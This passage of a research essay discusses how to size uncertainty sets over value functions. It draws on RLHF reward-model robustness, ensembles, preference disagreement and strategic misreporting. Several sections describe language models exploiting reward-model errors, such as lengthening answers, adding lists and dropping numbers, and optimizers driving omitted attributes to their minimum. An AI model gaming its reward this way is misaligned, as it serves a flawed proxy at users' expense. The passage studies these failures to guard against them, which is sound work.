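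By contrast, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports judgements that were stable for each person but differed between people. Participants rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Yet agreement between participants on overall similarity was only 0.373, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Because participants judged similarity rather than preference, these results illustrate stable differences between people but don't show how common such differences are in preference data.

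A study can also test for stable differences without repeating any item. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), which concerns emotional scenarios rather than AI outputs, measured how each person's ratings differed from other people's, separately for two halves of the scenarios. These differences correlated at 0.659 across the halves, and at about zero when the researchers shuffled the raters' identities. Noise alone would not have produced the higher correlation. Organisations that already record who gave each label could run this test on existing data.

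The *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains both kinds of disagreement. In it, 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system would be, from 0 to 100. Personal traits such as education and experience of online abuse explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Those percentages are small partly because most of the variation came from differences between the requests. They also exclude any lasting differences between people that are unrelated to the measured traits, so stable disagreement could account for more of the variation.

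Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined the same ratings for inconsistency. For three pairs of requests that differed only in wording, 70.8% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. In another dataset, PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 44 inconsistent PRISM cases and attributed 57% of them to people having no real opinion. Because these cases were already selected for inconsistency, that figure can't be used to estimate how many labels in general lack an opinion behind them.

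Discarding the least consistent labellers in PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests, because the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't neutral noise, but they leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. Their result also means that a filter intended to remove noise would remove mostly lenient people, some of whom may be lenient for good reasons.

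Stable disagreement can still come from a misunderstanding. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 cases in which the human majority and a majority of AI models disagreed about a user's intent, and found two systematic kinds of human error. One was judging by surface features, which better training would probably reduce. In another example, from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person may consistently read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Repeating the question can't reveal this misunderstanding, because both people will repeat their answers.

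In mental health, Jafari and colleagues found disagreement that clearer instructions seem unlikely to remove. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses using a shared rubric, after similar training. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 often treated as the minimum, and they disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. Their ratings differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another emphasised keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Three experts are too few to show how common each outlook is, but their differences show that the average rating may describe a form of care that none of them would practise.

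After correcting for noise and misreadings, we can use more answers to narrow the guesses about each person's values, but the guesses for people who really differ should stay separate.

### What a forced choice hides

Some people answer inconsistently because they have no single ranking to report. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the data used to train language models usually come from people who must choose one of two responses and can't mark them as incomparable. Someone who finds the two incomparable may choose differently on another occasion, and the system will then treat that person as irrational.

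Repeating questions is a weak test of whether people lack a preference or just make errors. The 68% agreement above would fit a 20% error rate in every answer, but it would also fit people who have no preference in 64% of comparisons, answer those at random, and never err in the rest. A third session wouldn't help, since all three answers would match 52% of the time under either explanation. Asking people directly is easier, provided that "I can't compare these" is a separate option from "about the same".

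The difference matters because forced choices can shrink the set around a ranking that nobody holds. Suppose an official accepts both r₁ and r₂ and tosses a coin whenever they conflict. The official picks A over B half the time. Now add a policy A⁺, which scores one point more than A under r₁ and the same under r₂. The official always picks A⁺ over A, but still picks A⁺ over B only half the time. No scores in the Bradley–Terry model fit these answers. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit places B midway between A and A⁺. It predicts that the official will pick A⁺ over B 68% of the time, when the correct figure is 50%, and A⁺ over A 82% of the time, when the correct figure is 100%. Ten thousand more answers would make these predictions more precise but no more accurate, and a size rule based on the number of answers would still shrink the set.

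### Sampling people

When the set is made up of people's values, its coverage is the actual share of people whose values it includes. A random sample of people can also put an upper bound on the share a policy leaves dissatisfied, without identifying a true value function.

Suppose the authority chooses policy B before drawing 59 residents at random, then finds that B satisfies all of them. If 5% or more of residents were dissatisfied, the chance of drawing 59 satisfied residents would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The authority can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of residents are dissatisfied.

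Choosing a policy after seeing the sample weakens this guarantee. If A, B and C each left 5% of residents dissatisfied, the chance that at least one would satisfy all 59 people could be as high as 14.5%. To pick among the three with the same confidence, the authority needs a sample of 80, because 3 × 0.95⁸⁰ is just under 5%. If the authority wants to allow for one dissatisfied person, it has to decide that before it sees the answers, and it needs a sample of 93 even for a single policy fixed in advance.

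The test is hard to pass. If every policy would dissatisfy 10% of residents, each policy has only a 0.2% chance of satisfying all 59 residents sampled. Small panels provide little evidence. Even if three psychiatrists had been drawn at random and all approved of a system, the same calculation would only show that fewer than 63% of psychiatrists disapprove. The 100 people in PluriHarms would be a large enough sample, but Li and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, so a bound based on their answers would apply to the people who could have been recruited there, not to the public.

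Since the dissatisfied residents could all live in one district, the authority may want the same assurance for each of ten districts. To have 95% confidence in all ten statements together, it has to sample 104 people in each district, or 1,040 in total. The bound limits how many people the policy fails but not how badly it fails them, as with random draws of value functions.

The answers must also mean what the authority takes them to mean. If a third of dissatisfied people say they are satisfied, out of politeness or because they have no settled view, the upper limit that 59 positive answers set on the true share of dissatisfied people rises to 7.5%. The calculation also leaves out future patients and anyone else missing from the list the authority sampled from. And if the authority included its value functions as guesses at a moral truth, a random sample can show how many people accept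 a policy but not that they are right to accept it.

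## Check what the size was tuned against: reward sets in language-model training

Training a language model requires scores for far more responses than people can rate, so developers use a reward model's scores. Some researchers now apply robust optimization to these scores, so they have to choose how large a set of reward functions to use.

In the usual procedure, as Liu and colleagues describe it, developers first train the language model to imitate good answers, then fit the reward model to comparisons between pairs of responses. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. They commonly subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's responses. Generating 64 responses and always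 keeping the one with the highest score gives a KL divergence of at most 3.2.

The penalty matters because reward models make errors that training can exploit. If a reward model slightly overrates long answers, the language model learns to write longer ones, and its score rises even if its answers get worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, which researchers call over-optimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained language models against other reward models that imitated it. As the KL distance grew, the imitations' scores kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

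### A ball around the learned scores

Wang and colleagues respond by treating the learned scores as uncertain. For a given prompt, suppose the possible responses have estimated scores r̂₁, r̂₂, …, r̂ₙ. The ambiguity set contains every list of scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ that satisfies

|s₁ − r̂₁| + |s₂ − r̂₂| + … + |sₙ − r̂ₙ| ≤ δ

The radius δ limits the total error, which may fall on a single response or be spread over many.

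In the full model, the set contains probability distributions over reward functions, because different users may value the same response differently. But a policy's expected score depends only on the average of those functions, so the problem reduces to the ball above. If half the users score a response 4 and half score it 0, the model treats it as if everybody had scored it 2. Each member of the set is therefore a guess at the average across all users, and disagreement between users doesn't make the set larger.

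Minimax-regret problems are often hard to solve, but this one has a simple solution. It starts with the level t at which the amounts by which scores exceed t add up to δ. If the responses scoring above t fall short of the best score by more than δ in total, t is raised until they no longer do. Each response other than the best then gets probability (score − t)/δ if its score is above t, and zero otherwise. The best response gets the remaining probability.

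If three responses have estimated scores of 3, 2 and 0 and δ is 2, then t is 1.5, because the first two scores exceed it by 1.5 and 0.5, which sum to 2. The first response gets probability 1.5/2 = 0.75, the second gets 0.5/2 = 0.25 and the third gets 0. The table compares this rule with maximin, using rounded probabilities.

| Radius δ | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
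| 2 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 10 | 0.47, 0.37, 0.17 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

At δ = 2, always giving the first response could lead to a regret of 1, because the second could be worth 4. The 0.75–0.25 split lowers the maximum regret to 0.75. The even split has the best guaranteed score, 1.5, but its regret could also reach 1.5, because the first response could be worth 5. At δ = 10, the maximin choice doesn't depend on the estimates, while minimax regret still gives more probability to the responses with higher scores.

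Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the minimax-regret policy has a true score at least as high as the maximin policy's, even if the estimated gaps between responses are wrong. This can fail if the ranking is wrong. For example, if the true scores were 2, 3 and 0, the even split would score 2.5 and the 0.75–0.25 split only 2.25.

Nobody can list every response a language model might give, so the training algorithm approximates the solution. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and adds a bonus to those with high scores but low probability under the current model. One version gives the whole bonus to a single response, and another spreads it over the group.

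### A radius that grows with distance

Wang and colleagues propose setting the radius with the rule

δ = δ₀ + α × KL distance from the starting model

To estimate the base δ₀, the developer uses the starting model to generate responses to a small set of pilot prompts. The reward model and a stronger held-out reward model both score the responses, and the typical total gap between their scores per prompt gives a first value for δ₀. The two models must share a scale, because otherwise the gap could be large even if they ranked the responses identically.

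The second term reflects the fact that a reward model tends to become less reliable as the language model moves away from familiar responses. Wang and colleagues justify it with a standard inequality that holds for every positive λ:

average error now ≤ (KL distance + log E₀[exp(λ × error)]) / λ

Here E₀ is an average over the starting model's responses, so the logarithm stays fixed during training while the KL distance grows. The coefficient α corresponds to 1/λ.

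But the fixed term depends on errors in very rare responses, which a pilot sample will usually miss. Suppose the reward model badly overrates a kind of response that makes up 1% of the starting model's output. By a KL distance of ln 100, or 4.6, training could make all of the model's responses that kind. In the experiments, the best version peaked at a distance of about 32, which is far enough for a flaw to spread to every response from only one in 10¹⁴. Measuring the gap again on the current model's responses during training would give a better basis for the radius than the pilot alone.

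In the reported runs with a growing radius, Wang and colleagues left out the base and set δ to α times a recent average of the KL distance. The radius therefore started at zero, which amounts to assuming that the reward model is exactly right about the starting model's responses. But the reward model disagreed with the held-out model on about 14% of response pairs. The inequality doesn't support starting at zero, because its fixed term remains at zero distance and is positive whenever the reward model makes errors. Without the base, α alone determined the set's size at a given distance, and Wang and colleagues chose α by searching over several settings.

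A developer can also limit how far the language model moves, instead of enlarging the set as it moves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much movement a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. After M comparisons and a KL distance of K, the improvement is at most

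σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is 13.3, so moving further than that can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would increase it to 15.6 and raise the maximum improvement by only 8%.

The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The formula is more useful for showing how the limit grows than for setting an exact cut-off. It assumes that a comparison gives no information about other responses, whereas real reward models generalise.

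### What the experiment found

Wang and colleagues trained a language model with about 0.5 billion parameters. Their reward model had 184 million parameters and agreed with the held-out model on 85.7% of response pairs. Each run had 300 updates, with 16 responses to each prompt, and the results are averages over five runs. The comparison included two standard training algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The table shows improvements over the starting model, measured when the held-out score peaked.

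| Method | Held-out score at peak | Training score at that point | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, spread bonus, growing radius | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Minimax regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case value (maximin) | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

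The difference between 1.43 and 0.79 supports using regret instead of worst-case value for this task, since both methods received the same information about the budget. But the version that gave its bonus to one response scored 1.17, less than plain GRPO. Minimising regret alone was therefore not enough to beat ordinary training, and how the algorithm estimated the bonus and changed the radius also mattered.

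The experiment ran PPO and GRPO without the usual KL penalty, so it doesn't show how the method compares with training that includes one. Comparing the methods at their peaks partly makes up for this, because it has a similar effect to stopping training before results get worse.

Wang and colleagues also tried two other reward models. When the reward model agreed with the held-out model on 95.2% of pairs, all the methods gave similar results, as one would expect when there is little error to correct. When agreement was only 73.6%, over-optimization was more severe and the methods differed more.

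### One reward model in several roles

According to the paper's appendix, the held-out model that scored the results also labelled the 20,000 response pairs that the researchers used to fine-tune the reward model. The paper's procedure uses it again to estimate δ₀ and to choose α and the other settings. Although it never directly supplied a reward during training, it influenced both the reward model and the amount of caution.

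The paper describes one validation set of 512 prompts and no separate test set. The researchers evaluated the language model on those prompts every five updates, so each reported peak is the best of about 60 measurements. They also tried 20 combinations of settings for the version that did best. If all 20 were equally good and their measured scores had noise with a standard deviation of 0.09, the best would appear about 0.17 better than the average, which is as large as the method's lead over GRPO. Averaging over five runs reduces this risk but can't remove a bias towards the particular prompts or the held-out model. A fresh set of prompts would provide a cleaner comparison.

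The selected α was 10, the largest value tested. The search therefore didn't establish how large the radius can get before it starts to do harm, which is what someone choosing a size would most want to know.

The experiment defines the held-out model as the truth, so the true value of any response can be looked up, and tuning on held-out data works as it does for a retailer. The experiment tests whether the method can recover a known target from an imperfect copy, and the 1.43 is good evidence that it can. This result doesn't establish that people would prefer the resulting answers or that the same α would suit them.

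The gap between two reward models can be a poor guide to how far either is from people's views. Suppose people value a confident but mistaken answer at 1. The reward model scores it 3.2 and the held-out model scores it 3, because both overrate confidence by 2 points. The reward model's error is then 2.2, though the gap between the models is only 0.2. A radius based on the gap would leave the correct score well outside the set, and a check against the held-out model would still give a good result.

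Errors in a held-out model can also make the gap too large. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that when researchers measure several reward models against one held-out model, its independent errors enter every comparison and look exactly like a mistake that all the reward models share. A developer could therefore widen the set in response to the held-out model's errors.

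Afrin and Shihab propose using two held-out models. For each response, the developer multiplies the reward model's gap from the first by its gap from the second. If the held-out models' errors are independent of each other and of the reward model's error, they cancel on average and leave the variance of the reward model's error. This independence is hard to achieve with models trained on similar data. In the paper's tests, the rankings from two held-out models had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, a radius that scored well under one model might well have scored poorly under the other.

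Even in mathematics, where an exact answer check could serve as one of the two standards, 80 pairs of responses were too few to give a useful guarantee. Afrin and Shihab estimate that it would take about 100,000 pairs.

A developer who has tuned a radius with one reward model could have people compare the final responses to prompts not used in the tuning. If that is too expensive, a reward model trained on different comparisons is the next best evaluator. The developer should also repeat the search for the best radius with the second evaluator. If the result changes a lot, the first search fitted the radius more to the evaluator than to the size of the reward model's errors.

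### From the mean to the minimum

A developer can also train several reward models, instead of drawing a ball around one, and use their disagreement to decide how cautious to be. Thomas Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the models' scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023): the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. When the researchers selected the best of many responses, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented over-optimization, but the mean did not with 25% label noise. Under PPO, even the two cautious rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely. A gold reward model again supplied the final scores.

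Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Treat the score r of a response as uncertain, with an equal probability for each model's score. An imagined adversary can change these probabilities to lower the expected score, but must pay β times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

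pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

If β is very large, changing the probabilities is penalized so heavily that the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum. For a normal distribution, the formula gives exactly mean − variance/(2β), which is the variance-penalty rule. A smaller β therefore has the same effect as a larger uncertainty set.

Suppose eight reward models score a response 1 and two score it 0.

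| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean − variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

At β = 0.1, the adversary puts more than 99.9% of the probability on the two models that score 0. The expected score is then almost zero, and the remaining 0.16 is the penalty for changing the probabilities. The approximation gives −0.09, which is lower than any model's score, so no weighting of the ten models could produce it. The approximation fails because it assumes a normal distribution, which has no lower limit, even though none of the ten scores is below 0.

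Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small. But the variance is hard to estimate too, and its typical error is about 71% with five models. A developer also most needs the penalty to be right when the scores split as they do above. A simple safeguard is to keep the result from falling below the lowest score in the ensemble.

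The formula doesn't give a value for β. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in training, although they note that the two serve different purposes. A developer who lets the language model move more freely is then also more pessimistic about the reward model. That is sensible, but this way of setting β uses no evidence about how large the reward model's errors are. The right β also depends on the scale of the scores. If all the scores are multiplied by ten, β must be multiplied by ten to keep the same choice.

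The mix of models in the ensemble also affects the result. If the developer adds 100 near-copies of the eight models that score 1, the pessimistic reward at β = 0.1 rises from 0.16 to 0.40, though the copies provide no new evidence. The minimum stays at 0. If the functions represented people's values instead of guesses, the same calculation would protect two dissenters less as the majority grew.

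### Errors that every model shares

Near-copies are common in practice. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs that differed only in random seed. The models were about equally accurate on data like their training data. But on two of the tasks, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. There was therefore a good deal of uncertainty that test accuracy didn't reveal, and part of it came from pretraining.

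Ensembles captured some of this uncertainty. On a summarization task, responses selected with a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs raised it to 90%.

The reward models in the ensembles still shared some errors. In a task that rewarded helpfulness, about 8% of the responses in the training comparisons contained lists. Training against the ensemble raised the share to roughly half. In another task, summaries doubled in length. In a third, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so penalising disagreement couldn't prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the language model had moved far from the training data, where all the reward models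 extrapolated in the same wrong way.

They also found evidence that the choice of evaluator affects how much over-optimization a developer sees. Their main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. When they used a separate language model that had not seen those comparisons, they found more cases in which further training reduced quality. A developer who tuned the amount of caution with the main evaluator would probably have chosen too little.

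Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is then

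k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

which gives 2.18 for nine judges. At the same correlation, no number of additional judges would raise it above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was still wrong 9% of the time. Counting reward models is therefore as misleading as counting the 200 hospital weights that came from four outlooks.

Afrin and Shihab separate each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part of its own. Suppose each part has a variance of 0.5. Averaging five judges then gives an error variance of 0.6, and averaging 1,000 gives 0.5005, because averaging reduces only the judges' own errors. Disagreement among the judges also reflects only their own errors, so it wouldn't increase even if the shared part's variance rose tenfold. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can identify the shared part.

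The experiment compared six ways of combining up to five judges to choose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. With all five judges, none of the other rules selected clearly better answers than the plain mean. The five-judge average selected correct answers about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did, and it overestimated the quality of the answers it selected by less. The language model that generated the answers was weak, so few of them were correct, and the test could have missed small differences between rules.

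A developer adding one more judge should therefore choose one whose errors have a different source, even if it is less accurate. At a correlation of 0.391, a tenth judge like Kohli's nine would raise the effective number of judges only from 2.18 to 2.21.

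## Check who acts as the adversary

The adversary in robust optimization is only a device for calculating the worst case. The wind on a bridge doesn't depend on which bar is weakest. An engineer can therefore guarantee that the bridge will hold if the load is in the set.

This would be true even if a saboteur chose the load, because the design withstands every load in the set. The absence of a real opponent helps in two other ways. The wind doesn't influence where the engineer draws the boundary of the set, and loads outside the boundary occur only as often as the weather produces them. A set of value functions can lack both advantages. A system that searches for high scores may find the outcomes that the set fails to cover, and the people who supply the value functions may choose them to get the decision they want.

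### Searching beyond the set

A railway example from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system that searches for the highest score can reliably find an error that a random choice would usually miss. The system controls two switches, and one of their four possible settings makes two trains collide. Its value function scores the other three settings correctly but gives the crash the highest score. A random check would find a correct score three times out of four, yet a system that maximises this function always causes the crash. Twenty switches would have 1,048,576 settings. If only the crash were scored wrongly, and still scored highest, a random choice would hit it less than once in a million tries on average, but the system would choose it every time. Cross and colleagues prove that such a function can exist, not that training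 is likely to produce one.

Enlarging the set can guard against this error if a new member scores the crash correctly, but not if every member leaves out the same thing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem. In the model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The system's objective covers only some of the attributes. The paper proves that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. Otherwise, the system could take resources from an omitted attribute and use them to raise one the objective covers.

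The same reasoning applies to a set of value functions that all omit the same attribute. Moving resources from that attribute to the others can raise the score under every function in the set. The worst score then rises and every regret falls, so neither maximin nor minimax regret will select a policy that leaves the omitted attribute above its minimum. This holds regardless of how many functions the set contains or how much they disagree.

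Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the damage has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of true value, the states that are at least that good and that resources allow form a closed and bounded region. Going far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either worse than that level or beyond the available resources. If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary for a result this general.

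### Errors of size and errors of dimension

Suppose hospital care has three results that matter: successful treatment x, equal access y, and the time z that staff spend listening to patients. None can be negative, and the budget requires x² + y² + z² ≤ 100. The true value is x + y + z, but the authority's value functions all leave out z. The table gives the maximin choice for three sets of these functions, with rounded figures.

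| Set | x | y | z | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current allocation, for comparison | 5 | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| Only 0.8x + 0.2y | 9.70 | 2.43 | 0 | 12.13 |
| Every weighting of x and y | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 |
| Every weighting of x, y and z | 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 17.32 |

The first set is too small because it contains only one view of how treatment compares with access. Adding the other weightings corrects that error and raises the true value by about 2 points, but staff still have no time to listen. This remaining problem is an error of dimension, which the authority can correct only by adding functions that score z. Until then, even a set containing every weighting of x and y leads to a worse result than the current allocation.

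The omission isn't always harmful. If the authority had started with x and y at 4 and z at 5, for a true value of 13, the second set would have improved matters. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result shows that optimization would do harm if an omitted attribute could fall far enough, but that there may be a limit to how far it can fall. Neth adds that the result's condition excludes any true value function with a limit on how bad things can get.

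Neth proposes a condition that is easier to check. It holds when an omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Optimization then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The current allocation meets the condition, because no allocation with z = 0 is worth more than 14.14, but the poorer starting point doesn't. Checking the condition requires only a ranking of states, so the authority could ask its advisers whether any improvement in treatment and access would make up for staff never listening to patients.

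Weighting attributes wrongly can do even more damage than omitting one. Cross and colleagues prove that an objective that includes every attribute but trades them off wrongly can lead to any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. In the hospital example, one of those states has x at 10 and the other two attributes at zero, for a true value of only 10. Omissions still need a different remedy, because adding more weightings protects only against wrong trade-offs.

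Extreme caution doesn't solve the problem either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system might do unlimited damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, the maximin solution is to switch the system off immediately. As less drastic remedies, they suggest keeping the omitted attributes at their current levels, in which case a suitable objective measures real gains, or changing the objective regularly as conditions change. Neth objects that both remedies require people to know about and measure the attributes that were omitted because they were too hard to measure. Stopping the system when things get worse requires less knowledge, but the harm may appear late or have another cause.

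Cross and colleagues favour designs that search less hard, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring options. If the railway system chose at random from the top 1% of its million settings, the chance of the crash would fall to about 1 in 10,500. The random choice makes the search more like an accident than an adversary. It helps less when the value function omits an attribute, because many high-scoring policies may take resources from that attribute.

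### People who know how the set will be used

Suppose the adviser who holds r₁ knows that the authority will use maximin. The adviser's true scores for A, B and C are 90, 60 and 75, but they report 90, 0 and 0. The lowest scores for B and C fall to 0 while A's stays at 20, so maximin selects A instead of B. The adviser gains 30 points, and the holders of r₂ and r₃ lose 40 and 10. If the authority could randomize, it would choose A with 46% probability, and the adviser would still gain. Rescaling each function to run from 0 to 1 would limit the effect here to a three-way tie, which the tie-break would then decide.

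The false report also makes the advisers appear to disagree about B. All three actually give B a score of 60, but after the false report their scores differ by 60 points. Sizing the set by the spread of reports would therefore add caution about the one policy they had agreed on.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that this can happen when developers train systems on people's comparisons. A method is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In their example, an action has two features, and one person cares only about the first while another weighs both equally. If both are honest, maximin selects an action worth 1/2 to each. If the first person pretends to dislike the second feature, maximin selects an action worth 3/4 to that person and 3/8 to the other. They also show that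 one dishonest person can make a method that maximises average welfare perform almost arbitrarily badly by claiming to care strongly about a feature that nobody values.

They also prove that, with k people, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare. The proof builds on a classic voting result that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule without randomness must either always follow the same voter or only choose between the same two options. If the rule follows one of ten people, it may select an option that is worthless to the other nine, even when another option is almost ideal for all ten. The 1/k limit also applies to randomized methods.

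*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the incentive arises once people understand how the developer will combine their answers. This is a dilemma for a public authority, which has good reasons to publish its rule.

### Rules that limit the gain

The authority could judge each policy by its median score instead of its worst. The medians for A, B and C are 50, 60 and 55, so it selects B. The false report leaves B's median at 60 and lowers C's to 45, so the adviser gains nothing. The median limits the effect of a false extreme score because it ignores extremes, but it also ignores extreme scores that are reported honestly. If two advisers held r₁ and one held r₂, the medians would be 90, 60 and 75, and the authority would select A, which scores only 20 under r₂.

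Trimming has the same drawback. With ten advisers, the authority could discard the lowest score for each policy and then apply maximin to the rest. This would stop one liar from pushing a policy's score down, but not two. It would also discard the low score of a single honest dissenter, which looks the same as a lie. The consistency filter that Ghafouri and colleagues studied carries a similar risk.

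A median of whole-policy scores isn't fully strategyproof, because an adviser whose score is the middle one can still move it. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore estimate the weight each person gives to each feature, take the median weight for each feature, and choose the policy with the best worst case given the uncertainty in those estimates. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that

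gain from misreporting ≤ κ√(d/n)

loss of average welfare ≤ √(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n)

d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons each person makes, and k the number of people. The factors κ and κ* are larger when the comparisons cover the relevant policies poorly. With 4 features and 100 people, the first part of the loss is 0.2. If κ* is 1, reducing the second part to 0.2 would take a million comparisons from each person. These are upper limits, so far fewer comparisons may be enough in practice. Recruiting more people can weaken the guarantee unless each person makes more comparisons.

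The proof assumes the system can set each feature independently. Hospitals with a fixed budget can't do this, because money spent on gaining the most years of life is no longer available for the sickest patients.

Taking medians feature by feature can also produce a value function that nobody holds. If three advisers each put all their weight on a different criterion, the median weight on every criterion is zero, and the result ranks all policies equally. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the reports, gives each criterion a third of the weight. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) notes that the geometric median is always a weighted average of the reports, but that the feature-by-feature median is harder for individuals to manipulate. Groups can still manipulate the feature-by-feature median. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) analyses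 how false reports can move the geometric median too. Each report pulls on it equally, however extreme the report is. If honest people disagree in many directions, their pulls largely cancel, and a few coordinated reports can shift the result.

Results are better for a system that makes many separate choices between two options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that deciding each choice by majority vote and following a randomly chosen person each time are both strategyproof if people's values are weighted sums of known features. Neither rule uses how strongly people feel, so exaggerating doesn't help. But the paper also proves that exaggerating always helps in ordinary training on noisy comparisons. For example, someone who would honestly choose an option 73% of the time can gain by choosing it every time.

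Ignoring strength of feeling can greatly reduce welfare. If nine people each gain 1 point from a decision and a tenth loses 100, a majority vote approves it. The paper proves that random selection's worst-case loss of welfare is unbounded, although the loss was limited in four real datasets covering kidney allocation, food donations, AI responses and moral dilemmas. Those datasets didn't contain a small group with strong preferences opposed by a large majority with weak ones, but protecting such a group may be the authority's main reason for including r₂. An error of dimension, where the features omit part of what people value, also makes the guarantee against false reports only approximate.

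*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) only limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. Under its method, each group does best by naming its true first choice. This assumes that groups care only about how likely the system is to select that choice, so a compromise such as C has no value to any of the three advisers.

### Opponents in operations research

Operations researchers could reply that they have long dealt with opponents who react. In a security game, a planner chooses a patrol schedule knowing that an attacker will study it. Suppose one guard protects two stores, worth 80 and 20 to a thief. If the guard always stays at the more valuable store, the thief takes 20 from the other. If the guard chooses at random and is at the more valuable store 80% of the time, the thief can expect only 16 from either. Sellers can similarly set prices that allow for customers learning to wait for discounts.

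These methods show that the problem can still be solved mathematically when an opponent reacts. The authority can likewise try to calculate the best response to a rule before adopting it. But the planner's calculation requires knowing what the stores are worth to the thief, and a seller can estimate customers' behaviour from past purchases. To predict how an adviser will misreport, the authority would need to know the adviser's true value function, which is what it is asking the adviser for. These methods also can't identify an attribute that nobody has listed.

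Another solution, used in auctions, is to charge people for their influence. The authority could select the policy with the highest total score and charge each adviser for the loss their report imposed on the others. The false report would still change the choice from B to A, but the adviser would gain 30 points and pay 50, so honesty would be the better strategy. However, this requires converting points into money and favours people who can afford to pay. Choosing by total score also gives up the worst-case guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical for human feedback.

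### Checks for an assessor

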